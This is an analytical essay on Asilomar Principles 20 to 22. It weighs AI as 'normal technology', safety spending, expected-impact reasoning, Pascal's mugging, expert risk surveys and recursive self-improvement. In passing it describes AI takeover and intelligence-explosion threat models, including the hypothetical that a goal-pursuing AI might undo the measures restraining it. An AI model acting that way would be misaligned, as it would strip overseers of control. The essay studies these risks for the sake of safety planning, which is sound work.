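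Kay Firth-Butterfield, then executive director of AI-Austin, objected to the word "advanced". She expected AI to cause profound change before it became advanced, and worried that political systems do not encourage long-term planning. Bart Selman said one danger of weak AI is that people overestimate it. Passengers in a self-driving car are astonished when it fails to brake before an obvious accident, because they forget that the car does not know it is driving. He expected this danger to fade as machines became smarter.

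Firth-Butterfield's objection is compatible with the principle's claims about advanced AI, but it exposes a problem with timing. A government that took the wording literally could wait for "advanced" AI, which nobody has defined, and ignore the systems already changing schools and workplaces. Deleting "advanced" would fix this, but it would also make the first half of the principle harder to believe, because the AI of 2017 was very unlikely to represent a change in the history of life.

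### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the strongest rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", and comparing AI to changes in the history of life encourages something close to that.

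Their argument depends on the stages between an invention and its effects. Researchers first develop a method, then companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of language models, followed by an AI code editor, people who make simple apps with it, and eventually software tailored to each user. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and most benefits and harms come from the later stages, so faster invention does not necessarily mean faster change in society.

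Self-driving cars are one of their examples. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because its games were simulated and its mistakes harmless. Developers of self-driving cars had to collect experience on real roads, and safety limited how quickly they could move to harder conditions, so a similar cycle of improvement took over two decades. Electrification was slow because factories had to be reorganized around it. *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* recounts the economic historian Paul David's finding that American factories needed nearly half a century after the invention of the dynamo to take full advantage of it. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

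Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from using it a lot. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study they cite estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to saving about a quarter of the time in those hours. AI can therefore be widely used and still have only a small effect on the economy.

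Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about cautious institutions such as hospitals, where one tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), citing an American Medical Association survey in which only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither shows how often a doctor changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer.

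The reply is stronger on AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated, know how to use their own models and do not have to reorganise a complex institution such as a hospital to adopt them. If AI greatly accelerated AI research inside these companies, slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back the growth in capabilities, and the resulting systems might help remove obstacles in the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot overcome obstacles outside the system, such as the need for real-world data or regulatory approval. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

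The reply most relevant to Principle 20, though, comes from *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), which argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier technological changes. The history of life supports this, since its great transitions took far longer than half a century. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, the consequences of AI will arrive gradually but may still be large. They decline to predict what follows the world they describe, and compare the attempt to forecasting computers at the start of the industrial revolution. Their main disagreement with the principle is about how far ahead it is useful to plan.

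### Firms and young workers in 2026

American firms are adopting AI steadily but not explosively. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) found that 22% used it, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census question. If growth stayed linear, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, compared with 27% a year before. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, and its respondents were not a random sample of businesses.

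In software development, a large increase in coding can bring a much smaller benefit to users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads. As Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, writing code was evidently not the only limit on how much useful software people got.

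The broader economy also looks fairly normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, the journalist Derek Thompson reported in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that GDP growth had been average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate.

Young workers are the main exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in an August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is compatible with Thompson's evidence, because an occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners. The effect may also not depend on a firm reorganising first, since a manager can leave a junior post empty immediately. However, the gap alone does not prove that AI caused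 it, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

These figures fit the normal-technology view well, but they are weak evidence against its opponents, who expected much the same. In a joint statement in Asterisk, both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three AI Futures contributors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both also agreed that if it did arrive within a decade, the result would not be normal at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor accept a conditional version of Principle 20.

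Early productivity figures are also hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the absence of large economic effects could mean that AI is spreading slowly, or that the economy is at the start of a "productivity J-curve". In a J-curve, measured productivity falls or stays flat while firms spend time and money reorganising, and the gains appear later. Someone studying British output in the 1780s would have had the same difficulty judging how much steam power would matter.

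Slow adoption offers less reassurance about misuse. Kapoor acknowledged in the newsletter that an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's adoption process. To address misuse, he and Narayanan rely on resilience, meaning defences spread across society, rather than on slow adoption. Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but considered AI's risks abnormal, partly because new abilities can surprise even the developers.

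### Commensurate care and resources

The word "commensurate" implies that people could do too much about AI as well as too little. Roman Yampolskiy went further than the principle when he told Conn that it is "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI.

Companies are investing heavily in AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on assets such as buildings and computing equipment, up 77% from $410 billion. Goldman Sachs puts the commonly cited forecast for the large American cloud-computing companies at $794 billion. That figure includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out other firms' AI investment, so the bank also made its own estimate of about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide.

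*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides the best available figure for the number of people working on AI safety. It estimates that there were the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research. The estimate for 2022 was 400, so the field grew by about 40% a year. The count is based on a list of known organisations, and the author told a commenter that the list had missed some, so the true number is probably higher.

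Planned capital spending of $794 billion is about $720 million for each of the 1,100 people working on safety. Comparing capital spending with safety spending requires a guess at what each person costs, including salary, office and computing. The costs per person below are illustrative, and the last row also assumes that the post missed two-thirds of the field.

| Safety staff | Assumed cost per person | Total safety spending | Capital spending per safety dollar |
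|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | $150,000 | $165 million | about $4,800 |
| 1,100 | $300,000 | $330 million | about $2,400 |
| 3,300 | $1 million | $3.3 billion | about $240 |

The ratio varies by a factor of twenty, but even in the last row capital spending is hundreds of times larger. The comparison also mixes years. If the number of safety staff grew by another 40% in 2026, the middle ratio would fall to about 1,700. Tegmark's 2017 complaint that "almost none" of the funding was going towards making AI beneficial still looks right as a description of proportions.

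It is harder to establish whether the proportion is wrong. Data centres are expensive because they contain vast amounts of hardware, but a small team may be able to develop a safety method that works in every data centre. Doubling the number of chips does not necessarily double the number of safety problems. Some valuable care also requires good ideas more than a large budget, such as correcting the assumption that somebody will know exactly which goal to give a machine. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Conn that AI researchers had wrongly assumed this.

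The count also leaves out much of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important. In their view, people control AI's effects mainly when they deploy it, so a hospital employee who tests a diagnostic tool, or a bank's fraud team, is helping to manage AI. A list of AI safety organisations would include hardly any of these people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American public investment in AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone, but the public total covers AI of all kinds, so it can't be used to estimate spending on safety.

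The number of safety staff also doesn't show whether anybody listens to them. A small team that can stop a release may provide more care than one ten times its size that can only advise against it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with NASA and Boeing, where people gradually came to accept warning signs because nothing terrible had happened yet. It acknowledges that major AI developers employ substantial safety teams and are more aware of the danger than NASA and Boeing were at a comparable stage. It describes the departure of safety researchers and the repeated revision of safety policies as consistent with the same gradual process, but says they could also be signs of organisations learning under difficult conditions.

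Safety research may also need to start early. Tegmark argued that even if people will not need certain answers for 30 years, finding them may take that long. A developer could therefore spend generously on safety and still fall short of Principle 20 by starting too late, particularly if the research has to be done in successive steps that extra staff cannot speed up.

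## Risks: effort in proportion to expected impact

Principle 20 calls for commensurate care but doesn't say how to measure it. Principle 21 uses expected impact as the measure, so the effort put into each risk should be proportional to its probability multiplied by its harm. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 10% chance of 100,000 deaths both have an expected impact of 10,000 deaths, so they deserve equal effort. Each deserves ten times as much effort as an accident that is certain to kill 1,000 people.

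*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people are drawn to likely harms and may dismiss unlikely ones as unrealistic, although an unlikely harm can be just as worrying if it is severe enough. The principle corrects this habit, and Bart Selman supported it for this reason in Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017). He was "quite certain" that the risk from very capable AI was not zero, and wanted part of the AI community, though not all of it, to take that risk seriously. Roman Yampolskiy also endorsed multiplying a risk's probability by its impact, since even a small probability matters a great deal when the harm would fall on everybody.

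### Patrick Lin and the very small probability

Patrick Lin agreed with the principle in general but found it ambiguous. He asked whether "commensurate" referred to the probability of a harm, the amount of damage or the expected utility, because each could lead to a different conclusion, as the table shows. The first two risks in the table are invented, and the third uses a probability Lin suggested.

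| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical software | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| An AI-assisted attack on power grids | 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Human extinction | 0.000001% | 8 billion | 80 |

Someone who ranks the risks by probability will work on the software first, someone who ranks them by damage will start with preventing extinction, and someone who multiplies the two will start with the power grids. Readers who know the term "expected impact" from statistics are likely to take it to mean multiplication. In everyday English, though, it could also mean the impact that people think most likely, and for a 5% risk of extinction, the most likely impact is none.

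Lin worried mainly about the multiplication itself. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had only a 0.000001% chance of happening, and predicted that such large numbers would "break the formula every time". His example doesn't break it, because a one in 100 million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 expected deaths. That is the smallest total in the table, so the risk warrants little effort under the rule.

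The result changes completely if future people count. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by Lin's probability of one in 100 million gives 100 million expected deaths. An official who divided a budget according to the table would then spend more than 99.99% of it on that risk, and almost nothing on software that had an even chance of killing a thousand people.

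Bostrom uses the same numbers to argue for what Lin feared. He calculates that reducing existential risk by Lin's figure of "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. He concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok". His estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is also cautious. He puts the potential at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if future minds run mostly on computers.

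Counting future people also changes how much worse an existential catastrophe is than an ordinary one. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but more than a million times worse if we also count the future lives Bostrom estimates and assume the survivors of the first war recover.

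Bostrom's sum assumes that the value of lives can be added together, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Many people reject the last assumption, because someone who is never born does not seem to be harmed in the way someone who dies is. Principle 21 leaves the question open because it does not specify whose losses count toward the "impact". Lin complained that two of the other principles implicitly assume consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he objected that rights and duties do not fit easily into consequentialist calculations. His complaint also applies to Principle 21, because a total of expected deaths does not show who is exposed to a risk or whether they agreed to it.

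### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call the extreme form of Lin's problem "Pascal's mugging". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected return is 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he hands it over. He can't find a mistake in the arithmetic, but almost everybody thinks he has gone wrong somewhere.

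Baumann (2009) replies in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise grows. If a promise ten times as large is less than a tenth as believable, raising the offer makes it worth less. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of any claim that one person's choice will affect a vast number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead people to dismiss such claims even when they were probable enough to deserve attention. Under the penalty, an astronomer who saw an asteroid heading for the Earth would have to distrust the telescope because the discovery was so important.

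Another reply is that the tiny chances cancel out, since Pascal can just as easily imagine a magician who rewards people for keeping their wallets. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and examines how far this would protect him from future muggers.

Baumann's reply is convincing against a stranger in an alley, but it is much weaker against Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, which depend on the Earth's future rather than on anyone's promise. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds on this difference. Its mugger, who wants a pint in a pub, appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions will affect it. His argument is much closer to Lin's worry. The cancelling reply still has some force against it, because without further evidence, buying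 a stranger a drink seems about as likely to harm the distant future as to help it.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but nobody accuses voters of being tricked, because the election and its consequences are not improbable. Similarly, one researcher may be very unlikely to prevent a disaster that is itself fairly likely, so work on existential risk need not resemble a mugging. Lin's case differs because the disaster itself is almost impossible.

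A probability as low as Lin's is also hard to justify for a technology that nobody has built. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger than that probability. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the experts have made a serious mistake, and that if they have, the true risk is also one in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a hundred times Lin's figure.

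### What researchers and forecasters expect

The largest surveys on this question come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

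The most recent round ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median had doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this bad, and 26% gave at least 25%. The question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that everybody will die. The general version has no deadline.

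The sample is large but far from ideal. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio notes that staff of leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions adopted an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high.

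Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, although the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent. Since the change in wording moved the date by 56 years, respondents probably don't have precise views about extinction either.

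Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. Existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, and it was the main concern of only 3%. This is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, because a researcher can put the chance of an eventual disaster at 10% and still worry more about the misuse of existing systems.

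Audiences who choose to attend events on AI risk give much higher estimates. At one public event at Harvard, the mean was 50.5% before the discussion began. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from prominent individuals that range from Yann LeCun's less than 0.01% to Yampolskiy's 99.9%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%.

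*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. That might explain some low estimates, but people who know the field well may have entered it because they were already worried. Whatever its cause, the disagreement is a serious problem for Principle 21. LeCun's estimate and Yampolskiy's differ by a factor of about 10,000, so even if both men followed the principle faithfully, their efforts would differ by the same factor, and each might regard the other's as absurd.

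Forecasters give lower figures when the question is narrower. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table combines the scenario forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with the overall forecasts from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

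| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

These forecasts concern catastrophic rather than existential risk. They leave out a peaceful but permanent loss of control, which AI Impacts includes, so some of them can be lower than the researchers' 10% without contradicting it.

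On any of these figures, AI is far from Lin's case. A tenth of today's population is 800 million people, so a 5% chance of at least that many deaths by 2100 means at least 40 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 2.4% means about 19 million. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction, LeCun's upper limit, would mean 800,000. These totals exclude people not yet born. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post that counts only the interests of existing people, estimates that reducing existential risk is still fairly cost-effective, though probably not the best use of money.

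The probabilities are only judgements about something unprecedented, and forecasters with good records on elections or wars may not predict it as well. But applying Principle 21 requires some estimate, and a planner who rejects all of these estimates has no obvious reason to assume zero instead.

### Dan Weld and the harms that may come first

Dan Weld endorsed Principle 21 but was uneasy about what he called its implicit premise, that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk. Strictly speaking, the principle does not depend on this premise, because someone who puts the probability at zero could accept the principle and conclude that the risk warrants no effort. But Weld was responding to the emphasis on "especially catastrophic or existential risks", which would be odd if the drafters thought such risks negligible. Judging by the surveys, many AI researchers now accept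 the premise, though Dietterich's refusal suggests that the people who answer may not be typical.

Weld expected systems built for a single task to do serious harm long before AGI arrived, as Knight Capital's had already done. The panel's forecasts support him on the order of events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. The forecasters most often expected it to involve cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Knight Capital's loss of $440 million was less than half of 1% of the financial threshold.

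NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports on a survey of 272 experts cited by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance of mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030 from AI that acquires dangerous capabilities, and a 21% chance from cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons development. In a 2026 poll of 103 researchers reported by Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years.

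A harm can come first without having the largest expected impact. A 62% chance of 50 deaths is 31 expected deaths, while a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 16 million. The smaller event could kill many more than the minimum of 50, but its death toll would have to be several hundred thousand times higher to match the expected deaths from the larger one. The expected-impact rule therefore supports putting more effort into the remote catastrophe, even if Weld is right about what will happen first.

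His better argument is that some research is useful for both. He wanted more research on machine learning systems that can explain their conclusions, so that a doctor could ask a medical program why it had recommended a treatment. He argued that people would need such explanations before they could trust an AGI, but would need them much sooner for limited systems. Dividing effort according to the size of each risk undervalues research that reduces several risks at once.

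### Nate Soares and the usefulness of effort

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected that attention should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention" rather than to the size of the risk. Suppose risk A has an expected harm of 100, and each unit of effort removes 0.1% of the remaining harm. Risk B has an expected harm of 10, but each unit of effort removes half of the remaining harm. Under Principle 21, A would get ten times as much effort as B. But the first unit of effort on B prevents 5 units of harm, 50 times as much as the 0.1 prevented by the first unit on A.

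Each further unit spent on B averts less. The second averts 2.5, the third 1.25, and the seventh less than 0.1, by which point a unit averts more if spent on A. The best division of 11 units is therefore six on B and five on A.

| Division of 11 units | Harm averted from A | Harm averted from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to expected harm: 10 on A, 1 on B | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Where each unit does most good: 5 on A, 6 on B | 0.5 | 9.8 | 10.3 |

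Soares is right about the arithmetic, and the principle would be better if it mentioned how useful the effort would be. But usefulness is often as uncertain as the risk. In 2017 nobody knew whether a year of safety research would remove a thousandth of the danger from superintelligence or a tenth. A large risk that seems hopeless to reduce may therefore deserve some exploratory work to find out whether it is. Principle 21 allows for this because it covers "planning" as well as mitigation.

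Soares also noted that Principle 21 regulates effort and does not forbid anyone from creating a risk. He thought two claims were missing: that people should avoid actions with an appreciable existential risk whenever possible, and that many methods of building superhuman AI, including the default ones, carry such a risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Without those two claims, a developer with that estimate can comply with Principle 21 by making a very large safety effort, even if the remaining risk is 5%.

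Soares proposed a replacement stating that machines that match or exceed people at learning and planning across many real-world domains would pose enormous accident risks worldwide if people mishandled them. It called for extraordinary care in developing them, and for relations between research groups close and trusting enough that nobody would feel pressure to rush or to neglect safety and security. This version is specific about the technology, the danger and the response, but it covers only accidents, whereas Principle 21 also applies to deliberate misuse. It also asserts outright the premise that made Weld uneasy, and it might well have failed to win 90% support at Asilomar.

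### From proportion to priority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The effort that Principle 21 requires depends on the estimate of a risk's expected impact. The 2023 statement drops this condition and assigns extinction risk a fixed priority. A researcher who accepts Lin's estimate of one in 100 million can sign Principle 21 and do almost nothing about extinction, but could hardly sign the statement in good faith. The signatories thereby stated the premise that Weld had left implicit. They also narrowed the subject to extinction, leaving out catastrophes from which humanity could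 recover and losses like Knight Capital's.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes the claim easier to test. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for biological causes. If those figures are right, the proportionality rule in Principle 21 would also place AI alongside the other two, which leaves little reason to choose between the principle and the statement. However, the figures don't cover extinction specifically, and the ranking could be different there.

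Soares's objection applies to the statement as well, because making a risk a priority helps only if there are measures to take against it. Governments already know that vaccines and disease monitoring help against pandemics, and they have decades of experience with nuclear arms control. The signatories did not name an equivalent for AI, and companies and governments have since adopted different measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the statement as evidence of broad concern and calls for halting the race through an agreement that would bind every relevant company and government. That is close to the first claim Soares found missing from Principle 21, that people should avoid appreciable existential risks in the first place. Signing the 2023 statement does not commit anyone to a halt, and the company heads who signed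 have continued to build more capable systems.

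## Recursive self-improvement: what the term covers and how it could accelerate

Principle 22 turns from risk in general to AI systems that improve themselves, an idea half a century older than the principle.

### From Good's machine to Principle 22

In 1965, I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity (Good, 1966). Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that, as readers quote him on the site Bookmate, it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

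The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it in work published in 2001 and 2008, and think he may have invented it. Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from ultraintelligent machines, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as a question about returns. It asks how much more an AI system could achieve if it spent its effort on making itself smarter.

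Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, the same average would have doubled their number every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene.

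Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", improvements become so much harder to find that self-improvement achieves little. For example, if ability grows with the logarithm of effort, raising the effort from a thousand units to a million only doubles the ability. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", one system rewrites its software and obtains more computers so quickly that it leaves everybody else behind. He also pointed out that the comparison with a reactor fails in one respect, because an AI system pursuing a goal might undo the measures that restrain it, while uranium doesn't push the control rods back out.

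Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguished an explosion in intelligence from an explosion in speed. A program that runs a thousand times faster may only reach the same conclusions sooner. Bostrom's 2014 book expressed the rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving a system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, or "recalcitrance". He expected a crossover point after which the system itself would supply most of the effort. Progress would then accelerate unless the remaining problems became harder at least as quickly as the effort grew.

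Principle 22 followed in January 2017. Its phrase "rapidly increasing quality or quantity" covers both better systems and more of them. The principle does not mention returns or recalcitrance, although Yudkowsky and Bostrom had based their accounts of rapid growth on them. It applies if rapid growth "could" happen.

### Which systems meet the conditions

People use the term inconsistently, as Cunningham and colleagues complain. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include a hammer used to forge a better hammer. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others emphasise acceleration, whether or not people still do some of the work.

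Principle 22 is narrower than the broadest of these definitions. It applies to self-improvement only when the improvement is recursive, the process could produce rapid growth, and the system was designed for it. Most familiar examples fail at least one of these conditions.

Self-improvement is recursive only if each improvement helps bring about the next, so a program that rewrites its own code doesn't necessarily qualify. A good compiler, which translates code written by people into instructions for a computer, can translate its own code into a faster version of itself. But the faster compiler still uses the same optimisation methods, so if it translates the same code again, it produces the same program and gets no faster.

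Ordinary machine learning also fits the term poorly. In *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), an interview published by FLI, the DeepMind safety researcher Ramana Kumar agreed that a system gets better at its task during training, but he didn't regard this as true self-improvement because the system cannot fundamentally change its own design. A person still has to supply new code and a new training algorithm for a dramatic improvement. On this view, AlphaZero's games against itself did not count as self-improvement.

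Automated search for network designs comes closer to recursive self-improvement. By the time of the Asilomar conference, Google researchers had built a neural network that proposed designs for other networks. Their program trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy and used the result to improve later proposals. However, the winning networks classified images or predicted words and did not design other networks. The search would become recursive if each winner replaced the network that had proposed it.

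AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Google's Gemini language models to write and test variations of a program. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that its discoveries reduced the time needed to train language models by 1%. Those models were versions of Gemini, so Gemini helped to train its successors. But a 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by only one day, which hardly speeds up the search for the next saving. People also chose the problems, and Google built the system to find algorithms of many kinds, so it is doubtful that AlphaEvolve was "designed to" improve itself. A version with much larger gains would still be worrying, whatever its purpose.

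The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, best matches the drafters' wording. It is a coding agent that edits its own program, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps promising versions as starting points for further edits. Its score on a standard set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers clearly designed it to improve itself recursively, but it changed only the tools and instructions around a language model, not the model itself, which probably limited how much it could improve. Whether it meets the growth condition depends on whether "could" refers to the system as built or to a version allowed to retrain its model.

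### When the system is a whole company

The principle is hardest to apply to an AI company whose models write most of its code while people set the goals. Anthropic already fits this description. Its models wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Each model is a general product that customers also use for letters and spreadsheets. It helps write the code for training its successor, but it does not redesign itself, and staff decide what the successor should be.

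Taken literally, Principle 22 may apply to none of the company's systems. Yet if each model did more of the research than the one before, the company could still produce the rapid growth that the drafters feared. The looser reading of "designed", which includes foreseeable results, fits this case better because the company expects to use each model to build the next.

Another solution is to treat the whole laboratory, including its staff, models and computers, as the "system". Yudkowsky similarly wrote about "agencies" rather than "agents" so that his argument would cover well-coordinated groups. Chan and colleagues point out that leading AI companies openly aim to automate AI research. A laboratory that succeeded would be a system designed to improve itself, so the question of design is easy to answer on this reading.

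The wording counts against this reading, because people normally use "AI system" for software, and the drafters mentioned people or teams when they meant them, as in Principles 5 and 9. The growth condition can keep the reading from covering chip companies, which have used computers to design better computers for decades. Each new generation of chips takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately.

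The laboratory reading is therefore workable, and it fits the purpose of the principle better than the literal reading. It also makes the principle harder to apply, because almost every AI company would meet the other conditions and somebody would have to estimate how quickly each company's research could accelerate. A legislator who wanted to cover this case would do better to name companies that automate AI research than to stretch the meaning of "system".

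### A model of the feedback loop

Chan and colleagues give a simple model of how fast such a process could run. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. The speed of improvement is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

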